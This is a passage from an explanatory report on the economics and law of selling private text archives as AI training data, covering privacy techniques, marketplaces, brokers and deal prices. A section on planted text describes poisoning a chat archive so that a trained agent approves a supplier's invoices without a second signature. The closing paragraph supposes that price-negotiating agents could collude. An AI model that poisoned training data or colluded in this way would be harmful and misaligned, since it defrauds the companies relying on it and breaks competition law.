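| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how an everyday scene continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer training methods, but the team says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The loss is largest on trivia, which is a serious problem for small archives because they are valued mainly for facts that appear nowhere else.

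Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested how privacy protection during training affects factual accuracy in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained GPT-J further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI products and related topics, most of which were too new for the model to have seen before. Then they had it write articles on those topics and checked the claims. Ordinary training raised the share of correct claims from 32.9 to 37.7 percent. With loose privacy protection (ε of 16) the share was 33.8 percent, and with stricter protection (ε of 8) it was 31.6 percent, slightly below where it started.

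The differences are small, and the one between ordinary training and loose protection wasn't statistically significant for these articles. But separate experiments found that a private model learned a fact only if the fact appeared several times in the training data. When the model hadn't learned a fact, it tended to generate a false statement instead.

Differential privacy suits a buyer who wants to learn how offices in general handle complaints, but not one who wants to know what happened to a particular shipment in 1987. The complaint-handling pattern recurs in thousands of threads, while the shipment's fate may appear only once, and the training software treats a fact that appears once the same way whether it is about a shipment or a person.

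### Training without handing over the text

An owner could also keep the archive and give the developer only what a model learned from it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a system for this at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. It works as follows:

1. The developer trains a model with 7 billion parameters on public text and gives a copy to every owner.
2. Each owner adds a module, which is an extra set of parameters, and trains only that module on its own text. The public model stays frozen, so modules from different owners all learn to work with the same base.
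3. The owners send back their modules but not their text. The developer joins them into one model, in which a router chooses the modules best suited to each token.
4. If an owner withdraws, the developer removes that module. The rest of the model works without further training.

The researchers simulated seven owners with collections such as news, code and Reddit posts. Adding the modules raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4, mostly because of large gains in mathematics and code. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news and barely affected anything else. In a smaller experiment with three owners, a model trained on the pooled text scored 51.5, compared with 47.8 for the modular one, but used twice as much computation.

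A module can still reveal text it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave their model the opening of an extract from each of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted how often it nearly reproduced the rest. It did so for 0.7 percent of them, compared with 0.1 percent for a model that had never seen the documents. The rate was 60 percent for a model trained for 100 passes over a small dataset. They advise owners of private or sensitive text to add differential privacy, which brings back the loss of quality.

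The method also favours large owners. Each module was trained on 50 billion tokens, about three times the size of Spirit's messages by the August count. The firm of twenty would have to train on its chat 3,200 times to reach that total, and even a small fraction of that repetition would risk the memorisation the owner wants to avoid. The owner also needs the computers and staff to train a module. A hospital group or a national library could manage this, but a startup that is closing down could not. Withdrawal also depends on the developer's cooperation, since nothing in the method stops the developer from keeping a copy of the module.

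### Selling text that people wrote for another purpose

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that collects personal data for one purpose can't use it for an incompatible one without consent or a specific law that allows it. Compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, what the people in the data would expect, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect those people. Training another company's AI is only distantly related to the work employees write messages for, so a seller would struggle to argue that it is compatible.

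Consent is hard to rely on because it must be freely given, and European regulators doubt that staff can freely refuse their employer. Former employees are under less pressure, but they can withdraw consent later. The buyer also needs its own legal basis, and must normally tell people that it has their data unless that would take disproportionate effort. Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion and union membership, all of which come up in office chat.

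These duties don't apply to anonymous data, so it matters whether replacing names with numbers makes records anonymous. A company that keeps the key linking numbers to names still holds personal data. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same records may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But a recipient who could name many of the writers for $4 each would find it hard to argue that it has no such means.

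The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which mainly helps when a company breaks a promise. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures. A company that sold its customers' messages for training after promising never to share them would risk a similar order. Few companies make such promises to their staff. Patients have more protection, because a hospital generally needs their written permission to sell records that identify them.

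California comes closest to the European approach. Its privacy act limits companies' use of personal information to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it, or to another purpose that fits the context of collection. It also lets people opt out of the sale of their information. But it mainly covers companies with more than about $26 million in annual revenue or with data on at least 100,000 people, so the firm of twenty would probably fall outside it.

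Wei and colleagues note that people in both places can ask a company to delete their data. Deleting it from an archive is much easier than deleting it from a trained model. But Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that removing some people's details from the text, even before training, can cause a model to memorise other people's. A developer using FlexOlmo's design could remove a firm's whole module, but not just the messages of one employee who objected.

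## Marketplaces for many small sellers

Selling Spirit Airlines' records took three months and a judge's approval. Few owners of small archives could afford that process even once, and selling to three buyers would mean repeating much of it for each. A marketplace could find the buyers, check the text and write the contract once, then spread the cost over many sales. Several companies have tried to build one since 2024. Most of their platforms now charge AI companies for reading web pages, which does little for owners of private archives. The known payments are mostly small.

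### A price for every page

Cloudflare's network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, so it can block an AI company's crawler before it reaches a site. Its Pay Per Crawl service instead lets the site's owner charge the company at least $0.001 a page. Cloudflare bills the company, keeps an undisclosed share and passes the rest to the owner. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) takes these details from a guide by Prebid, which makes advertising software for publishers.

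The average web page has about 1,750 tokens by Epoch's figures, so the minimum price is $0.57 per million tokens. That is about 1/140 of what a developer pays per token for the text of a used novel. At the minimum price, the weekly newspaper with 31,200 archived articles would earn $31.20 from a crawler that read them all. Owners can charge more, but a crawler that keeps a copy of a page pays only once, however many answers it later draws from that page.

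It isn't clear that anyone is paying through Cloudflare's service yet. In May 2026, managers told investors on the company's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that they were "in discussions" about it. The service was still in closed beta in November, and Cloudflare had not named any AI company that pays through it.

TollBit does something similar without owning a network. When a bot requests a page, the site redirects it to TollBit, where it can pay a fee set by the publisher, according to the media trade site Digiday. Publishers can also charge by the question instead of by the page. According to TollBit's *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free*, it sent more than 2.6 billion bots to its payment page in the first half of 2026. If every bot had paid a tenth of a cent, the total would have been $2.6 million, or about $370 for each of the more than 7,000 sites TollBit had in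 April. Many of the bots presumably left without paying.

TollBit co-founder Olivia Joslin said the revenue publishers earn is "not going to make their year", as Tobitt (2026) reported in *Publishers urged to embrace future where bot readers provide majority of revenue*. Her co-founder, Toshit Panigrahi, said local news and specialised trade titles can charge more because buyers can't easily replace them. The founders have a service to sell, but Google's payments are consistent with what they say.

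Google runs a pilot that pays about 100 websites when their pages feed its AI answers. One early participant earns more than $1 million a year, and a later one has collected $50,000 to $60,000. Several smaller sites have received less than $1,000 over several months, according to *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026), which cites an article in The Information. Sites with devoted readers on niche subjects, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more.

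Under Google's rules, a page earns money only if it influenced the answer while the model was writing it, not if Google added a link to it afterwards. Google hasn't explained how it calculates the amounts, which change from month to month. Several large publishers have stayed out, hoping for a better offer, but a small site's absence would probably make little difference to Google.

### Marketplaces run by the buyers

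Microsoft announced its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026. Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a system in which publishers set the terms, AI companies choose which content to license, and Microsoft reports how they used it. Microsoft designed the system with the Associated Press, Condé Nast, Vox Media and other large American publishers. Its own assistant, Copilot, was the first product to use the publishers' articles, and Yahoo was joining as an outside buyer.

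Microsoft promises to pay for "delivered value" but has given no prices. According to Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?*, its partners spent six months trying to work out what the phrase should mean, including how much more an investigative report should cost than football scores. A publisher can set a minimum price, but a buyer with other sources of football scores will not pay it.

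Microsoft says the marketplace will accept publishers of all sizes. However, it licenses articles for chatbots to look up when answering questions, so it would not suit a historical society hoping to sell 10,000 scanned letters as training data.

In February, Amazon showed publishing executives slides that mentioned a content marketplace alongside its main AI tools, according to Reuters' *Amazon plans to launch AI content marketplace* (2026). Amazon then said it had "nothing specific to share", Publishers Weekly reported. Amazon's web delivery network, CloudFront, lets sites charge for each request, much as Cloudflare does.

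Brookings objects that the companies whose AI answers are drawing readers away from publishers now also run the systems for paying those publishers. Microsoft, for example, operates a market in which its own assistant is a major customer. Microsoft sees what every publisher charges and how useful each one's articles are, while a publisher sees only its own reports. A publisher can leave, but it has few other markets to sell in.

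Collective licences remove the need to price each seller's work separately. The Internet Licensing Collective already offers one contract for the articles of about 1,500 media organisations. Brookings proposes going further, with a law that would let developers use published work in return for royalties at set rates. Publishers could opt out and make their own deals. Brookings argues that the music industry has shown collective licensing can work at scale.

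A collective that licensed text for training would find it harder to divide the money than a music collective does. Radio stations can count how often they play a song, but nobody can count how often a model uses a novel it trained on, so the collective would have to use a cruder measure, such as length. A legal right to train wouldn't help much with private archives either, because the owner could still refuse to hand over the files.

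### What became of Human Native

Human Native, a London startup, set out to build a general marketplace for training data. It planned to offer fairly standard contracts, take a commission on each sale, and combine the text of publishers too small to interest an AI company alone (Kahn 2024, *Startup that wants to be the eBay for AI data*). It raised $3.6 million and hired several former Google executives.

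The work turned out to be hard to automate. "It is not eBay yet," said Tim Palmer, an adviser. Staff had to find the datasets themselves and, after matching a seller with a buyer, help both sides negotiate.

Cloudflare (2026) announced in January that it had bought Human Native for an undisclosed sum. In *Human Native is joining Cloudflare*, Allen and Smith describe the team's new work as helping websites make their content easy for AI systems to find, read and pay for. So one of the few firms trying to broker training data for small owners now works mainly on access to websites. Brookings warns that large technology companies may buy startups that promise to protect publishers. Cloudflare says that nearly 80 percent of leading AI companies are its customers.

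Cloudflare employees Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote in *Content Independence Day, one year on* in mid-2026 that licensing was still "largely bespoke", that supply and demand were hard to match, and that nobody had settled how to value content.

### Judging text without taking it

A buyer has to read an archive to know what it is worth, but by then the buyer already has a copy. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem with selling information in 1962.

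If buyers can't inspect archives before buying, good ones sell for less than they are worth. Suppose ten owners offer archives of help-desk tickets, five worth $60,000 each and five, full of automatic notices, worth $10,000 each. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $35,000. Owners of good archives who have a better use for them will refuse, which lowers the average value of the remaining archives and therefore the next offer. A startup that is closing down may still sell a good archive at the low price because its alternative is to delete the files.

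The simplest remedy is a sample chosen by someone other than the seller. One percent of the five years of chat at a firm of twenty is 156,000 tokens, a little more than a novel. That is enough to reveal an archive full of duplicates. It does not reliably show how many tickets have a complete trail from complaint to repair, because randomly chosen messages are separated from the rest of their conversations. Sampling whole weeks would work better.

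In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) propose that a marketplace train small models with and without a sample from each archive, use known scaling patterns to estimate how the full archive would affect a large model, and rank the archives for each buyer's task. They list two unsolved problems. The tests might cost too much with millions of datasets, and results from small models might not carry over to complex tasks such as those in practice environments.

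Special hardware could let a buyer test the whole archive without seeing it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe processors with a sealed area that hides the data and the program inside it, releases only agreed results, and certifies which program ran. A sale could work like this:

1. The buyer writes a program that counts, say, the tickets with a complete trail and a repair that passes its tests.
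2. The seller reads the program to make sure it reports only those counts, since a dishonest one could smuggle out the text.
3. The seller loads the encrypted archive into the sealed area, where the program runs.
4. The buyer gets the counts, with a certificate that they came from that program and that archive, and makes an offer.

This protects the seller well if the hardware is secure, but the buyer has to know in advance what to count. According to the survey, combining AI with this kind of technology is still at a very early stage. Escrow needs less engineering. A neutral firm holds the buyer's money and the seller's files, runs the agreed tests, and releases both if the archive passes.

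Neither method shows who owns the text, so a buyer who is satisfied with the quality still needs a lawyer. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas treat ownership as a separate barrier, because rights and consent can remain uncertain even after an investigation.

### Similar archives and few buyers

Owners of similar archives weaken each other's bargaining position. Suppose three closed companies each ran a help desk for dental clinics. The first archive a developer bought would be worth $60,000 to it, the second would add $15,000, and the third $5,000. If the developer negotiates with each owner separately, it can tell each one that it could manage with the other two. If they believe it, each accepts about $5,000, and the developer pays $15,000 for text worth $80,000.

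The same effect harms people who would rather keep their words private. An employee who refuses to sell their emails gets little protection if colleagues sell their copies of the same threads.

Small owners can sell their data together. Shutterstock, which licenses other people's photographs and video, expected $138 million from AI licensing in 2024, according to Quartz, and its big technology customers paid $25 million to $50 million each. Pools of personal data have earned much less. More than a million people have contributed to Vana, a startup run by Anna Kazlauskas, who co-wrote the research agenda on data economics, and typical payments are a few dollars a person.

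A pool of three dental archives could ask for up to $80,000, but only if no fourth company undercuts it. Competition law might also prevent this, since rivals generally can't agree on prices. A broker that buys the archives outright avoids that problem, and then the broker has the bargaining power.

There are also few buyers. Of the 73 public data deals Jia and colleagues collected, OpenAI was a buyer in 24, Google in six and Perplexity in three, while eight had undisclosed buyers. Competition makes a big difference to the price, and an owner with only one interested laboratory doesn't have it. Rival bids pushed Google's offer for Spirit's records from $5 million to $10 million.

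Joslin expects many smaller buyers to appear, because startups are building specialised search tools and agents on top of the big models. A team of five with $2 million can't negotiate with hundreds of publishers, so it needs a platform. That is plausible for web pages at a fraction of a cent each, but a startup that size won't pay $60,000 for one archive. Small buyers might rent access to archives, though, much as they rent the models.

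### What a broker changes

The legal work for a small archive can cost nearly as much as for a large one. Suppose a company's chat and tickets would be worth $60,000 to one laboratory. A lawyer spends 60 hours at $400 an hour on the customer contracts, the freelancers' agreements and the sale itself, which comes to $24,000. Reviewers spend 500 hours at $30 an hour looking for personal details that software missed, which costs $15,000. An engineer charges $6,000 to convert the files. The total is $45,000. An archive ten times larger might need ten times as much review but about the same legal work.

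That leaves $15,000 to share. If the laboratory and the owner split it evenly, the owner gets $7,500 for an archive worth $60,000.

Now suppose a broker checks the archive once and sells copies to three laboratories, each of which would still get $60,000 of value from it. The broker charges each laboratory $40,000, pays the $45,000 for checks, and splits the remaining $75,000 with the owner.

| | One laboratory | Three laboratories, each doing its own checks | Three laboratories, one broker |
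|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the laboratories | $60,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Cost of checks | $45,000 | $135,000 | $45,000 |
| Left to share | $15,000 | $45,000 | $135,000 |
| Owner receives | $7,500 | $22,500 | $37,500 |
| Laboratories gain, in total | $7,500 | $22,500 | $60,000 |
| Broker keeps | nothing | nothing | $37,500 |

Everyone gains, and the owner gets five times as much as from selling to one laboratory. This generously assumes that the archive is worth as much to each laboratory when its rivals have it too. But even if it is worth less, three sales leave more to share than one as long as each laboratory gets more than $20,000 of value from it, a third of what it was worth to a single buyer.

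The even split between broker and owner is more doubtful. The owner's alternative is worth $7,500, so a broker with no competitors could offer $10,000 and keep $65,000. A public record of what brokers pay would help owners more than almost anything else, but nobody publishes one.

The broker pays for the checks before knowing who will buy, and if only one laboratory does, the broker loses $5,000 before paying the owner anything. Brokers will therefore prefer archives like ones they have sold before.

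An archive worth $30,000 to each laboratory could not sell directly, because the checks cost more than that. Three sales through the broker would leave $45,000 to share after the checks. An archive worth $10,000 to each laboratory would need five buyers to cover the checks, even through a broker. Most very small archives are probably in this group.

### Resale and planted text

Once a laboratory has the files, a seller can't easily tell whether it passed them on. The terms of use are soon lost. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets, which found that over 70 percent left out the licence and over half of the stated licences were wrong. They want software to record where each text came from and how developers used it, but they acknowledge that developers may not want to reveal how they build their models.

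A seller can put a different invented invoice in each buyer's copy, so that a leaked file can be traced to the buyer who leaked it. The mark might also be detectable in a model trained on the file, but rewriting the archive as synthetic text could remove it. Contracts are better protection when the buyer is a large company with a reputation to lose. An owner worried about smaller buyers should keep the text and sell only answers to questions about it.

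Buyers worry that a seller could plant text that changes how a model behaves. Suppose someone adds 200 messages to a firm's chat archive, all casually mentioning that invoices from a certain supplier don't need a second signature. An agent trained on them might later approve that supplier's invoices at another company without one.

At ten words a message, the firm's five years of chat contain 1.25 million messages. In 500 hours, at a minute per message, the reviewers would read 30,000 of them, including about five of the planted ones. But reviewers looking for names and phone numbers have no reason to flag a dull remark about signatures. Software that scans every message has the same difficulty unless someone specifies what to look for.

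A model can recall text planted in a large training set, as the Hubble experiment showed with biographies. This doesn't prove that planted messages would change an agent's decisions, but it does suggest that a buyer can't rely on the rest of the training text to keep a model from learning them, especially if the buyer trains on the archive late and repeatedly.

Sabotage is probably much rarer than padding, because a seller paid by the ticket has an incentive to generate thousands more with a chatbot. Buyers can ask for exports directly from Slack or the email provider instead of files the seller has handled, and compare them with records that are harder to fake, such as the dated history of code changes. They can also hold back part of the payment until they have tested a model trained on the archive. Each of these checks adds cost, which a large broker, unlike a lone seller, can spread over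 many archives.

### Who gets paid in the recorded deals

Most of what outsiders know about prices comes from lists of public deals, and these lists give different totals. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Rob Kelly's newsletter had counted 91 by June 2026, while Jurcys and Fenwick put the total for all kinds of rights holders at about 280 in April. Different definitions explain some of the gap, but even the number of deals is uncertain.

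Jia and colleagues found a sum for only 16 of their 73 deals. Fifteen of those did not share revenue with creators and totaled $677.3 million, using the low end of any range. News Corp's $250 million contract alone would be more than a third of that. Six deals did share revenue with creators, but only one had a published payment, of $2,500. Jia and colleagues conclude that creators' royalties round to zero.

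The numbers don't support a conclusion that strong. Five of the six sharing deals disclosed no payment, but creators may still have received one. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, HarperCollins received $5,000 a title, and the author's half of that is $2,500, so the $2,500 figure is probably the payment for a single book. If 1,000 authors accepted, they would have received $2.5 million in total. Creators' share is still small, but it is slightly above zero.

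The HarperCollins price is $40,000 per million tokens for a novel-length book. Per book, it is nearly ten times the $510 that the budget Meta discussed would have allowed, and 500 times the cost of a used copy.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas sort deals by how the buyer pays. Some buyers pay by the unit, such as €0.30 to €2 for a music track or $1 to $4 for a minute of video. Others pay a fixed fee for access to a whole collection, as in most large news deals. News Corp took part of its payment in credits for OpenAI's services, so it received less cash than the headline sum, and the credits give it a reason to stay with OpenAI. Buyers can also pay people to clean and label data, or commission new material.

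Paying by the unit is the easiest way to get money to creators, because each book or song has a known author. It works when the units are clear and have similar values. An office archive has no such unit, since a single help-desk ticket may have a dozen authors, some of them customers.

Creators can do better when they bargain together. Journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde get 25 percent of its AI licensing revenue because their unions pressed for it, but their share depends on the newspaper making a deal.

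### Forecasts of the market's size

Research firms' estimates of this market can conflict. Quartz quotes Fortune Business Insights, which valued the whole market for AI training datasets at $3.59 billion in 2025, and MarketIntelo, which valued dataset licensing alone at $4.8 billion in the same year. The second figure is about a third larger, even though licensing is only one part of the dataset market.

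The two firms' estimates for 2025 can't both be right unless they measure different things. One may include the labour of labelling data, for instance, and the other images and video. MarketIntelo projects $22.6 billion by 2034, or growth of about 19 percent a year from a starting point that a rival firm puts much lower. Brokers' emails to companies have cited $45 billion of spending on private data, about ten times either estimate for 2025.

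The disclosed deals can't settle the matter, because most sums are secret. A large total doesn't show whether the money goes to fifteen publishers or fifteen thousand small companies, so an owner deciding whether to pay $45,000 for checks should ignore all three figures and look at what similar archives have sold for.

### Brokers or software agents

The worked example shows the main reason to expect brokers to dominate. With three laboratories, the broker saves two rounds of checks, or $90,000, and the saving grows with every extra buyer. Buyers would also rather sign one contract than a hundred, and a broker that has sold them good archives before doesn't have to prove itself each time. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas expect brokers to become gatekeepers for these reasons, and warn that brokers will raise the cost of trading and split the market into separate networks.

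The opposite case rests on software agents that would negotiate for small owners, as Jurcys and Fenwick propose. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs are low enough, people can trade rights until the rights belong to whoever values them most. Individuals have never been able to trade copyright that way, but an agent given an owner's terms could answer thousands of requests a day.

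Some of the infrastructure for these marketplaces exists. Shao (2026) reports in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that in November 2026 Amazon began letting companies give an AI agent a budget and rules for buying software. Nolan (2026), in *Parag Agrawal’s AI startup wants to pay publishers*, describes a platform from Parallel, a startup founded by the former Twitter chief executive Parag Agrawal, that shows owners how agents use their work and helps them get paid. Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase are setting up a foundation for payments between machines. Allen and colleagues are more skeptical of cryptocurrency for this purpose and say its supporters have yet to show that it beats ordinary payment systems.

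Software and web pages are easy to buy automatically because the seller lists a price and the buyer knows roughly what it will get. Archives are harder to buy this way, but AI could do much of the checking. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, a model could read the firm's entire chat for $156, while human reviewers would cost $15,000 to read a fortieth of it. If the total cost of checks fell from $45,000 to $5,000, three laboratories checking separately would leave $165,000 to share, compared with $175,000 through a broker. The broker's advantage would shrink from $90,000 to $10,000, so an owner could refuse a bad offer without losing much.

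Even if software can check an archive cheaply, the check still has to satisfy the buyer. If the software misses a patient's name or a freelancer's copyright, somebody has to pay for the mistake. A broker with money can promise to, but an agent or a startup that has shut down can't. Brokers may therefore remain as insurers even if agents take over the reading and negotiating, and they would then charge for the risk in each archive instead of the hours spent on it.

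Jurcys and Fenwick expect agents to miscoordinate, come into conflict and collude, and they want legal rules, technical limits and human oversight to prevent this. If three agents for the dental archives colluded by learning not to undercut each other, their owners would get a much better price, but the agents would be doing what competition law forbids the owners to do themselves.
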